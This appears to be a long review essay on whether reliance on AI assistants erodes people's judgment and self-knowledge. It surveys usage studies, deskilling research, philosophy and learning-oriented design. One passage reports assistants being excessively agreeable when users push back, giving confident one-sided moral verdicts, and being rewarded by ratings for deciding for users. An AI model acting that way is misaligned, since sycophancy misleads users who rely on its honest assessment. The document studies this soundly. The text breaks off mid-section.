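People who give an AI's answer may still be able to work out their own later. Shaw and Nave's experiments offer a little evidence on this. In the second and third, everyone could use the chatbot on all but one puzzle, which came at a random point. Without a time limit or payment, people solved that puzzle 46.9% of the time in one experiment and 42.4% in the other. In the first experiment, people who never had the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. The comparison is limited because the groups came from different places and some people reached the unaided puzzle before they had used the chatbot much. Still, there is little sign that having the chatbot for the other puzzles made people worse at solving one alone.

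This doesn't contradict the losses Liu and colleagues found after people used a chatbot for fractions. Their participants practiced one skill and then took a test on it, while each of Shaw and Nave's puzzles had its own trick, so practice on one may not have helped with the next. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show how people develop judgment over months.

Adopting someone else's answer can be a step toward forming one's own judgment. A student may repeat an adviser's view of a moral question, notice a month later that it has an unacceptable consequence, and work out a better view. Another student may answer every question alone and never improve, because nobody challenges the answers. To tell these two cases apart, researchers would have to test people again later, with new questions and no AI, and check whether they could give reasons for their answers and recognize when they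 didn't yet have an answer.

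## Evidence from everyday use of AI

In studies, researchers may suggest questions that people would rarely ask a chatbot otherwise, such as one about the uniforms in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Everyday use is harder to study because the conversations are private and people decide how much to use AI. Researchers have used chat logs, hospital records and surveys, and in one trial they paid people to stop using AI for two weeks.

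### How often people ask what to do

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a version of Claude, the company's chatbot, to sort about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, each with a different user. In about 6%, people asked what they themselves should do, such as whether to take a job. Of these conversations, 27% were about health, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about money. Some of these questions are mainly about facts, while others depend on what the person values. For example, whether to take a job in another city depends partly on how much someone would miss their friends.

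*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations. "Practical guidance" was the largest category, at 28.8%, but it covers much besides personal decisions. Only 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection. Yet *Brainrot* (2026) describes surveys by Zao-Sanders in which "organizing one's life" and "finding purpose" ranked second and third among all uses of AI. Those surveys relied mainly on Reddit posts, and people are probably more likely to post about finding their purpose than about routine tasks such as fixing a spreadsheet.

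A small share of conversations can still involve many people. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than a billion users. Of the 121 participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% said they asked a chatbot for advice on personal decisions at least a few times a week, and 12% said they never did. Personal use is also growing, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026).

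Counts of people asking for advice leave out the decisions they delegate without asking for any. If the newcomer's assistant books dinner on its own, no question appears in the log. A Stanford team studied delegation more broadly in a pilot program that Anthropic ran in 2026. More than half of the conversations it analyzed involved tasks that affect other people or are hard to undo. In nearly three quarters, however, people set the direction, and they usually adapted what Claude produced. Misunderstandings also often led people to clarify what they wanted.

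### Asking AI for moral verdicts and scripts

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations in which AI might override a person's own values. They had Claude models classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of their categories are closely related to the worry about early help:

- **Value judgment distortion potential:** the user hands moral judgments to the AI. In a moderate case, someone regularly asks it to decide what is right or wrong. In a severe case, they do so systematically, perhaps saying that they trust only its ethical guidance.
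- **Action distortion potential:** the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values. In a moderate case, they regularly do this with significant but isolated decisions. In a severe case, they do it with many decisions in different parts of life.

Severe cases of each kind made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate cases were more common, especially in personal matters. A third kind covers false beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle included a moderate or severe case of any of the three kinds, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software development.

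In the value judgment cases, users nearly always asked the AI for a verdict, such as whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. The AI often answered confidently after hearing one side. In the action cases, it wrote breakup messages and romantic texts, sometimes with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Users rarely objected to these responses.

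When people do object, the AI may give in. Anthropic found that Claude was excessively agreeable in 18% of guidance conversations when people pushed back and 9% when they didn't. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships, compared with 9% across all guidance conversations. Someone who argues with a chatbot to work out their own view may therefore just hear their first opinion repeated. Anthropic reports that newer models were excessively agreeable less often in tests.

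Sharma and colleagues define values as deep principles that guide a person across situations, so the newcomer's taste in restaurants wouldn't count. They also believe people must discover their values for themselves. They define harm as a judgment or action that doesn't match the person's own values, which is hard to apply to someone who hasn't yet formed any on the subject. The definition also covers only a particular situation, not whether the person becomes less able to judge the next one.

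### What users thought of these conversations

Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. This is a warning for developers who train assistants on such ratings, because users may reward an assistant for making decisions for them. But people may have liked these conversations because the advice was good. The ratings came only from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a reply that asked what they valued.

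Ratings were below average when the conversation contained signs that someone had actually made a judgment or acted against their own values. This is partly true by definition, because the classifier counted expressions of regret as one of those signs.

In the main sample, Sharma and colleagues found signs of such actions in 0.018% of conversations, or roughly 270 of the 1.5 million. One group of about 50 conversations involved people who had sent messages the AI had written or coached them on, often to partners or relatives, and then felt that the words weren't their own. These people knew their own preferences well enough to recognize the mistake afterwards.

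The researchers found no conversations in the main sample in which a user had clearly adopted a moral judgment that conflicted with their own values. This is only slightly reassuring, because someone who accepts the AI's judgment and remains happy with it won't express regret, and someone who regrets it a year later is unlikely to return to the same chat to say so.

### The limits of reading transcripts

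The classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. The scale had only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so a mild case rated as moderate counted as a success. Small errors can also distort the rates of rare categories. If one conversation in 2,000 is severe, a classifier that wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the others will roughly double the count. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

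The scale also doesn't measure benefits. A conversation that helps someone clarify their values is rated "none", the same as one about a spreadsheet formula. The study therefore can't show whether AI more often replaces people's thinking about their values or helps with it. One participant in Fell's energy interviews did get this kind of help.

A transcript seldom shows what people did next. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (Tannenbaum, 2026) examined 67 conversations about buying something. The assistant offered options, places to buy or conditional advice in 52 of them. In the 47 follow-up messages, nobody said they had bought anything or definitely would. Transcripts also seldom show whom else people consulted. In Anthropic's guidance study, 22% of people mentioned other sources of support, such as family or professionals, and others may have had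 them without saying so.

Companies also control most of the data. A researcher quoted in Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* says that no independent source can corroborate the companies' reports. The pilot with Stanford partly addresses this by letting outside teams choose their own questions, but the teams saw only totals and categories. Anthropic acknowledges that classification errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations.

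### Doctors working without AI again

Hospital records can show how well people do a real job after months with AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The clinics used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date, so the researchers could check how well the doctors did without it.

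In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The difference was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

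The doctors may have come to rely on the software and looked less carefully without it, but other changes during the study could also explain the fall. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors might miss more, and the new patients might have had fewer adenomas. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the later period, a lower rate than they had achieved without it earlier, though that gap could be due to chance. The largest falls were at the clinics with the highest starting rates, which might have fallen anyway if they had been unusually high by luck. Comparing these clinics with similar ones that didn't introduce AI would have helped to separate these explanations.

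A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
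|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), compared with 0.69 times for adenomas in Poland. A loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely in this group. However, AI hadn't helped these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it much. Everyone went through the three periods in the same order, so this study also can't fully separate the effect of AI from other changes over time.

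An editorial on another study, by Okumura and colleagues, is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. Overall, the evidence that AI makes doctors worse at colonoscopies is weaker than the Polish figures alone suggest. In any case, these doctors could lose only a skill they already had, so their records can't show whether AI keeps people from learning a preference.

### Surveys about critical thinking

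In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers who use generative AI and collected 936 examples of how they used it. People who were more confident in the AI reported thinking less critically, while those who were more confident in their own abilities reported thinking more critically. In *AI Tools in Society* (2025), Gerlich studied 666 people and found that those who used AI tools more often scored lower on critical thinking. Gerlich attributes much of this link to cognitive offloading, which means leaving mental work to the tools.

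People often misjudge how AI affects them, as the Turkish students and the readers of ChatGPT's moral advice did. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites reviews that caution against using people's reported trust in AI as a measure of whether it changes their decisions. Someone who reports making less effort may also have needed less, for instance because the AI's answer was easy to check.

Gerlich's correlation could arise even if AI had no effect on thinking. People who dislike working through arguments may turn to AI more often, and age or education could affect both AI use and test scores. Randomized trials of skills avoid this problem, but most are much shorter than the months or years of use that surveys cover. Both surveys measure critical thinking, which is a matter of judgment, so they don't show whether people know their own preferences.

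### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. About half had to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI web addresses and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Those who avoided AI assistants for all 14 days earned an $80 bonus.

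Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after the trial ended. The 14-day group also saw more people in person, and the two groups spent about the same time working. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for productivity rather than company, so AI may have been replacing small interactions such as asking a relative for a recipe.

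Two weeks after the trial, people in the 14-day group also reported feeling more competent and more autonomous, by 0.18 standard deviations each. Neither difference had appeared at the end of the 14 days. The trial didn't measure self-knowledge, and people can feel autonomous without knowing what they want. The newcomer could feel in charge of her evenings because she books her own dinners, but still misjudge which ones she will enjoy.

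The trial shows that researchers can take AI away from regular users for long enough to study the effects. In the 14-day group, 81% of those who completed the final survey had fully complied. Dropout is a bigger problem than noncompliance, because 26% of the one-day group didn't complete that survey, compared with 14% of the 14-day group. Researchers could use the same method to study how well people know their own preferences.

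Such a study would need to record whom people turned to instead of AI, since some participants asked friends, family or colleagues for help. If the newcomer lost her assistant for two weeks, she might let a colleague pick the restaurants. All the participants had been using ChatGPT for at least a month, and often much longer, so taking it away could show whether they recovered something they had lost. To find out whether AI keeps people from learning a preference in the first place, researchers would have to start with people who are new to the choice, as in the ideal test with newcomers to a city.

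## Philosophical arguments about finding out for oneself

Suppose researchers ran the ideal test with newcomers to a city, and the people whose assistant chose for them were the happiest. Some philosophers would still argue that those newcomers had lost something. Others would see no loss, or one that people are entitled to accept.

In the first case, an assistant chooses a woman's dinners, neighborhood, hobbies and job, and it always picks what she would have come to love. On her own, she would have ended up with the same life after several years of mistakes.

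The second comes from *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026). Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realized she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". Suppose she would never have realized this without the algorithms, and that the realization led her to a way of life she values deeply.

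### Mill on choosing as practice

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), gives three reasons not to follow custom blindly. Other people's experience may be too narrow, or they may have misunderstood it. Their conclusions may be right for most people but wrong for someone unusual. And even if a custom is good and suits a person, following it only because it is the custom does not develop any of that person's distinctively human abilities.

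A well-informed assistant weakens the first two reasons. Mill observes that a man can't get boots that fit unless someone makes them to measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and that fitting him with a life is no easier. A personalized assistant offers something close to made-to-measure. In the first test case its choices always fit, so only Mill's third reason could apply:

1. Perception, judgment and even moral preference are "exercised only in making a choice".
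2. These abilities, like muscles, improve only with use.
3. Someone who does a thing just because others do it makes no choice.
4. So that person gets no practice in working out what is best, or in wanting it.

The conclusion covers both judgments and preferences. Mill thinks that people who never ask what they prefer may eventually have no preferences of their own.

The first premise seems too strong. A woman eating a dinner that someone else booked can still notice what she likes. In the experiment with fictional aliens, people who studied examples chosen by a computer learned about as much as those who chose for themselves. But Mill also lists abilities that people don't use when they eat a dinner someone else chose, such as foreseeing the results of a decision and having the firmness to stick to it. Mill writes that people exercise these abilities in proportion to how much of their conduct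 they decide for themselves. By that standard, the woman loses little practice by letting someone else choose her dinners and much more by letting them choose her career.

Mill also allows for guidance. He treats customs as evidence of what others have learned, and he thinks an ordinary person can follow a wiser one "with his eyes open". If the woman asks the assistant for its reasons and finds them convincing, she has made her own choice.

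Mill accepts that someone might be "guided in some good path" without using these abilities, but asks what their "comparative worth as a human being" would be. He thinks it would be a considerable loss to exchange people for machines in human form, even if the machines could build houses, fight battles and say prayers. But this thought experiment doesn't show that the woman in the first case has lost much. She loves her work, gets better at it and has friends, so her life still contains most of what would disappear if machines replaced people.

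### Paul on experiences nobody can preview

Mill assumes that people who choose for themselves can foresee something of the results. L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale, argues that they often can't do this for the biggest decisions. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, defines a transformative experience as one that teaches people something they could learn only by having it, and that also changes what they care about. Having a first child, emigrating and joining the military can all be examples. The argument runs as follows:

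1. People usually make big decisions by imagining what each option would be like for them and comparing the results.
2. Nobody can know what a truly new kind of experience is like before having it, just as no description can convey light blue to someone who has never seen color.
3. The experience may also change their preferences, so they can't know what their future selves will care about.
4. They therefore can't make such a decision rationally in the usual way.

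Paul suggests that people decide instead by asking whether they want to discover who they would become.

One objection is that other people's experience can substitute for one's own. Brown cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that someone deciding whether to have a child can rationally consider how parenthood turned out for people with similar lives and personalities. An assistant with data on millions of people might make this comparison better than friends could. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of *Transformative Experience*, Paul accepts that people can decide this way but finds it unsatisfying, because it leaves out what the experience would be like for them. But an unsatisfying method can still be rational, and someone who mainly wants to be happy may be content with a good forecast.

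A bigger problem for the forecast is that preferences may change. Paul imagines a person whose friends have all become vampires and love it. Their advice is hard to use because they now have vampires' preferences. Similarly, there may be several things the woman in the first case "would have come to love". Either nursing or law might turn her into someone who loves that work. The assistant could predict this correctly, but that wouldn't settle which job to choose, so it would have to either decide what kind of person she becomes or ask her.

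But Paul's argument doesn't favor deciding without help, because the woman can't know beforehand what parenthood will be like either. She learns that by becoming a parent, whoever suggested it. An assistant would mainly hinder people from finding out for themselves if it steered them away from new experiences because the results were hard to predict.

### Vallor on moral practice

The philosopher Shannon Vallor uses the term "moral deskilling" for the loss of moral skill that can follow when machines handle the situations in which people would practice it. *The Future of Military Virtue* (Vallor, 2013) applies the idea to autonomous weapons. If software decides whom to attack, soldiers may get too little practice in deciding when force is justified.

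The *TWCF Project Description*, a research plan from the Australian National University, sets out the premises of one version of the argument. Moral judgment is a kind of practical wisdom, and people develop it only through practical experience. If automation takes away that experience, they will lose the skill or never acquire it. Charles Ess, who writes about digital ethics, calls never acquiring the skill "no-skilling", and this is closer than losing it to the worry about early help.

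The premise that moral judgment is a skill is old. In *Virtue as a Skill*, Stichter finds the comparison in many ancient Greek discussions of virtue. But the comparison is imperfect, because moral mistakes are often harder to discover than mistakes in other skills.

Vallor argues that deskilling remains a significant risk even when a person supervises the machine and steps in when necessary. Someone who only approves the apologies that an assistant drafts may face a similar risk, since they never have to work out what they did wrong.

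Automation might also free people to practice judgment on harder problems. In a later chapter, *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (2017), Vallor warns that this may not happen by itself. Past automation eventually created richer kinds of work, but current technical, political and economic conditions may disrupt that pattern.

In *Tools of war and virtue*, Hovd puts more weight on institutions as a source of deskilling. If Hovd is right, how an army or a hospital assigns responsibility may matter more than how much any one person has practiced.

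The researchers at ANU propose testing the argument's empirical claims with social psychology experiments rather than waiting for long-term studies, because the technology is so new. The trials with fractions and programming make the claims more plausible, but those trials tested skills with right answers. Vallor's argument also concerns judgment rather than taste.

### Learning who one is from an algorithm

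According to Brown, being authentic involves at least two things. The first is acting on desires one endorses on reflection, which a lawyer fails to do if she chose her career to please her parents but really wants to paint. The second is understanding oneself, which people do largely with help from others. For example, a mother might ask a son who wants to be an oncologist how he would feel about giving patients bad news several times a month. Her question could help him discover a preference he already has or form a new one. Brown thinks recommendations helped House in a similar way.

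The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to "listening to algorithms" about one's own mind. Doyle's example is the Amazon Halo, a wristband that inferred its wearers' emotions from their tone of voice. Someone who says "I'm angry" only because the band reported it has stopped making up their own mind and is relying on generalizations about other people. Brown replies that House didn't defer to the recommendations. They prompted her to ask whether she might be bisexual, and she had to answer that herself.

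People can also misread what a recommendation says about them. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose social media feed fills up with posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. Farah concludes that she must behave like a conservative, so she sees less of her conservative relatives. But the system was mostly responding to her address in Whitechapel, a part of London where many Muslims live. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain their suggestions. House could compare the suggestion with her own attractions, but Farah had no easy way to check whether she behaved like a conservative. An algorithm is probably a safer source of self-knowledge when people can check its suggestions against something else they know.

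House's discovery is still her own, even though it began with an algorithm. Many people get their religion or politics from their parents, and we usually still consider those values theirs. A better test than where a value came from is whether the person would still hold it after learning how they came to have it. House knew where her question had come from and still accepted the answer. The test isn't perfect, because an influence that lasts long enough could change what someone accepts on reflection. People may also fail to notice an influence, as happened with most of those who wrote with a slanted assistant.

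House is only one person, and Farah is fictional, so these cases show what can happen but not how often. They also show a drawback of making assistants wait for instructions. Brown points out that if House had fully controlled her feeds, she would probably never have asked for the playlists that made her think about her sexuality.

### The case for letting the assistant choose

House's experience has precedents. Brown notes that people choose careers because trusted friends or relatives believe they would flourish in them, and follow guidebooks' advice on where to stay. Nobody has time to try every career or cuisine, and Mill thinks it would be absurd to live as if nobody had learned anything before we were born. Human advisers also have limits that an AI assistant may not share. For example, a parent may know about only a few careers and care too much about which one their child picks.

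Unlike an assistant that books everything, friends usually disagree with one another and leave the decision to the person they are advising. This is a reason to listen to other people as well as the assistant, but not to give up the assistant.

Rafieian and Zuo showed that relying on a better predictor can also be rational for people who know their own tastes. But an assistant may be better at predicting one thing and worse at another. Brown points out that someone might watch a video for twelve seconds because they enjoy it, because they hate it, or because their spouse has started talking to them. A system that predicts viewing time well may be poor at predicting what people would endorse on reflection. The assistant in the first test case meets a much higher standard, because it can predict what the woman will love.

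Delegating small choices can leave more time for important ones. *Requiring choice is a form of paternalism* (Sunstein, 2017) describes Smith, who is very busy and would rather think about her most important concerns than about which health insurance plan is right. If she delegates that choice and spends the time on raising a child or deciding whether to change careers, she may learn more about her deepest values than she would by comparing plans. She would also get more of the practice that Mill considers valuable.

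That benefit depends on how she uses the time and whether the choices she hands over are really small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes how love can change people gradually, through steps that aren't transformative on their own, such as smiling at someone or having coffee with them. An assistant that decides where a newcomer spends every evening could therefore influence whom she marries. This isn't necessarily a loss, because chance already often decides whom people meet.

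Sunstein mainly argues that forcing people to choose for their own good is paternalistic. Mill opposed paternalism partly because individuals usually know their own interests better than outsiders do. Sunstein applies this to the example of Jones, who expects a specialist to choose a better retirement plan than he would. If Jones knows his own interests best, others should respect his decision to delegate. A separate argument, based on autonomy, is that adults are entitled to decide what to delegate, even if they decide badly.

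People may delegate too much because learning to choose takes effort now and the benefits come later. Sunstein (2014) acknowledges this in *Choosing Not to Choose*, but notes that opponents of paternalism would normally respond by giving people better information, not by taking away the option to delegate. People also make the opposite mistake of spending too long on a choice. Sunstein concludes that whether people should choose for themselves depends largely on how burdensome deciding is and how much harm errors would do.

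The paternalism objection is strong when an adult has asked for help. It gives much less support to an assistant that acts before anyone asks, because the user hasn't yet decided to delegate. Giving people better information also has limits because, if Paul is right, nobody can tell the newcomer exactly what she would miss, either by never making certain choices or by making them all herself.

### Which arguments depend on the evidence

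If the ideal test found that people who relied on an assistant knew their preferences, and could make judgments, as well as anyone else, Vallor's argument would be much weaker, at least for the kinds of judgment tested. Mill's claim that people must make their own choices to develop their abilities would also be much weaker. But Mill also thinks a person's own way of arranging their life is best "because it is his own mode", and no experiment could refute that. Doyle's objection to deferring to an algorithm about one's own mind would still apply, since it doesn't depend on the algorithm being wrong. Paul's argument about what people can know beforehand doesn't depend on the test either.

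If the test instead found a large loss, the autonomy argument for letting adults delegate would still hold, because people may knowingly accept a loss. The argument that delegation frees attention would be harder to defend, because its supporters would have to show that people learned enough from the choices they still made themselves to make up for what they missed.

The first test case leaves out whether the woman can say what she loves and choose well on her own. If she can, the main remaining objection is Mill's, that she has done too little of the choosing, and she may reasonably not care. If she can't, her happiness depends on the assistant continuing to work and to choose in her interest. Even someone who thinks only happiness matters has reason to worry about this dependence.

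## Designs meant to keep people learning

Designers can try to reduce dependence on AI by changing when people can get help, how much the help reveals, or what people have to do before they see it. Most tests of these designs measure skills and judgments rather than preferences.

### A button that reveals the best move

In *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025), Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani tested access to help among 216 chess club members who trained on an app for 12 weeks. The members all had at least a year of prior training and could earn bonuses of up to $150, according to Glessmer's *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (2026).

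Everyone played against a chess engine set to their level. At critical points, the app alerted them to an excellent move without revealing it. After they played, the app confirmed that they had found the move or showed them the one they had missed. Some players, chosen at random, also had a button that revealed the best move. According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, Poulidis's page about the app, this button was the only difference between the two groups.

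INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that players who had a button for AI help did better during training games but worse when tested without help. They improved by 30%, while players without the button improved by 64%. Those with the button pressed it about five times per game in the first week and 11 in the last, even though they knew the risk. One told the researchers that using it "won't win me games against humans later on".

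They also played 24% fewer training games, and many said the button made training less rewarding. If improvement were proportional to games played, playing 24% fewer would have reduced a 64% gain to about 49%, so less practice could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

The losses came from asking for help with positions that were difficult but within a player's reach. Asking for help with very easy or very hard positions made little difference. Players chose when to ask, so this pattern is weaker evidence than the comparison between the groups. Losses were smaller for highly motivated players, but they were no smaller for stronger players than for weaker ones.

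INSEAD Knowledge concludes that educational software should decide when to help. The study supports a narrower conclusion, because the groups differed in both the kind of help they could get and who controlled it. No group could ask for alerts that hid the move, and no group had an app that decided when to reveal moves. The results show that unlimited access to answers reduced learning, but not that players would have chosen bad times to ask for hints. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) treats when a model steps in and how much it reveals as separate things to measure, and the same distinction would help here.

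Giving people answers doesn't always harm their learning. In *Learning with AI Assistance* (Karny, Mayer and colleagues, 2024), 189 people played a game in which they steered a square to intercept moving targets. Some saw an AI's suggestions for their next move during the first eight minutes, then played for eight minutes without them. The early help didn't make them worse at playing alone, but it didn't measurably improve their play either. The 16-minute game also gave them much less time to form a habit than 12 weeks would.

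### Making people think before they accept an answer

Knowledge at Wharton suggests making learners wait 30 seconds for a hint. The chess study didn't test this, but *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) had already tested a 30-second wait in a different task. The paper calls such obstacles "cognitive forcing functions". The idea comes partly from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt doctors' snap judgments.

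In one study, 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Three quarters of the time, a simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to remove. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice.

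When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its advice picked the right ingredient to remove only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people who faced one of the three obstacles and 49% for people without AI. Results didn't differ significantly between the obstacles, so there is no sign that answering first worked better than waiting.

Across all the meals, people were about as accurate with an obstacle (57%) as without one (56%). A rough calculation from these averages suggests that obstacles lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. With obstacles, people rejected more bad advice, but they probably rejected more good advice too.

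Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it, though the dislike was mild on average. When asked whether they would like to use the system often, people rated it 3.78 out of 5 without obstacles and 3.62 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. People did find the system more complex with obstacles. It was clearer that people who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

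The researchers also compared people by "need for cognition", meaning how much they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, obstacles raised the share of completely correct answers from 2% to 11% among people high in need for cognition and from 3% to 6% among people low in it, though the smaller rise could be chance. But on the easier part, finding the ingredient to remove, the two groups gained almost equally. The evidence that obstacles mainly help people who already like thinking is therefore mixed.

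Nobody took a test without AI afterwards, so this experiment shows that people checked advice better, not that they learned more about food.

People may not recognize which obstacles help them. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a piece of writing before they saw the draft. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions did the most to stop people from accepting poor work, and didn't make the task more demanding. But users found it more helpful to be asked what would happen if a step changed, so a company that chose between the two versions by user ratings would have kept the less effective one.

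### Explaining where people are likely to go wrong

An assistant can also answer immediately and try to teach through its explanation. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), 628 people chose exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor group activities. The AI suggests pilates.

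If an AI system recommends pilates for someone named Natalie, an ordinary explanation lists everything in favor of pilates. A contrastive explanation addresses the mistake the user is likely to make, which the system predicts with a model trained on earlier people's answers. For Natalie, it mentions that many people would choose resistance training, and then explains only the difference, that pilates does more for flexibility.

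Buçinca and colleagues tested contrastive explanations, which compare the AI's choice with a prediction of the answer people would typically give. People who got these explanations later made better decisions alone than people who got ordinary ones, and were no less accurate while they had the help. In another version, people answered first and the AI compared its choice with theirs. They learned about as much as people who saw the predicted answer, but felt less competent and less in control. So at least for this skill, help given before people answer can teach them if it addresses what they would probably have got wrong. The study tested only short-term learning.

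The method would be riskier for questions of taste. Natalie's preferences were given in the question, and an expert had helped define the best answer. If an assistant told the newcomer that many people would choose the lively restaurant but she would prefer the quiet one, it could influence the taste it was predicting.

### Adapting the help to the person

Since different people may need different help, a Harvard team built software that chose the help for each question. In Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the software could offer nothing, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both. It learned from 142 people's earlier answers which kind worked best in which situation, taking into account their need for cognition and what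 they already knew. The designers defined success as

r = (1 − λ)p + λd

Here p is 1 if the person gets the current question right, and d is 1 if they later get a similar question right without help. The software optimizes for immediate accuracy when λ is 0 and for learning when λ is 1.

The researchers tested it in two experiments, with 316 people and then 964. In both, the accuracy version led to better decisions than always showing a recommendation and an explanation. In the first, people high in need for cognition got 75% right with it, compared with 59% on their own and 71% for the AI alone. But the software had data on whether each AI recommendation was correct, which a real assistant wouldn't have, and it often withheld help when the recommendation was wrong.

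The learning version was less successful. In the first experiment, people low in need for cognition learned more with it than with the accuracy version, but no more than people who always saw a recommendation and an explanation. In the larger experiment, the adaptive versions didn't lead to significantly more learning than any alternative. An article from Harvard's engineering school presents the system as a possible answer to lost expertise but leaves out these weaker results.

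Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people may have learned little because the explanations gave facts about exercise but didn't show how to weigh one goal against another. Someone forming a preference may mostly need to learn how to do that weighing.

The table compares the designs for skills and judgments.

| Design | How researchers tested it | What people gained | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
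| Alerts without a button that reveals the move | 216 chess players, 12 weeks | 64% improvement, compared with 30% | Worse results during training games |
| Answering first, waiting or clicking to see advice | 199 people, one session | 27% correct when the AI was wrong, compared with 8% | Seemed more complex; one version added 30 seconds per question |
| Contrastive explanations | 628 people, one session | Better unaided decisions than with ordinary explanations | No loss of accuracy, but no test of lasting learning |
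| Help adapted for accuracy | 316 and 964 people, one session each | More accurate decisions | Software knew when the AI was wrong |
| Help adapted for learning | Same experiments | More learning for one group in one experiment | Often less accurate than the accuracy version |

### Helping people form a preference

The closest work on preferences is *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026), which argues that shopping assistants wrongly treat customers as experts who can say what they want if asked. Someone buying a first pair of hiking boots may never have heard of lug depth (how deep the tread is), so asking which depth they prefer won't help.

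Their model of such a customer, COPREF, divides a product's features by what the person needs in order to form a preference:

- **Search features**, such as price, need only a question.
- **Experience features** need examples. Someone may not know which neckline they like until they see a few.
- **Credence features** need an explanation. A choice between viscose and lyocell, for instance, means little to someone who doesn't know how the fabrics differ.

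The customer starts with preferences about only a few features. Each time the assistant uses the right method for another feature, the customer's preference about it becomes known, or "unlocked".

The researchers tested these ideas with 25 people who imagined buying a sweater. For each of ten features, people could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Everyone asked for examples or an explanation at least once. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing the examples they had requested and 75% of the time after explanations.

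Any answer that wasn't blank counted as a preference, so someone who typed "V-neck, I guess" counted the same as someone who had just realized they hate crew necks. There was also no comparison group that got the same question twice without new information, and some people in such a group would probably have answered the second time too.

Saracay and colleagues then built COSHOP, a test in which AI models help simulated customers find clothes, films or books. The model has up to five turns of conversation before it searches the catalog and recommends five items. The customer picks one, using only the preferences they have formed so far. "Team accuracy" is how often the customer picks the target, an item that a real person had bought or rated highly.

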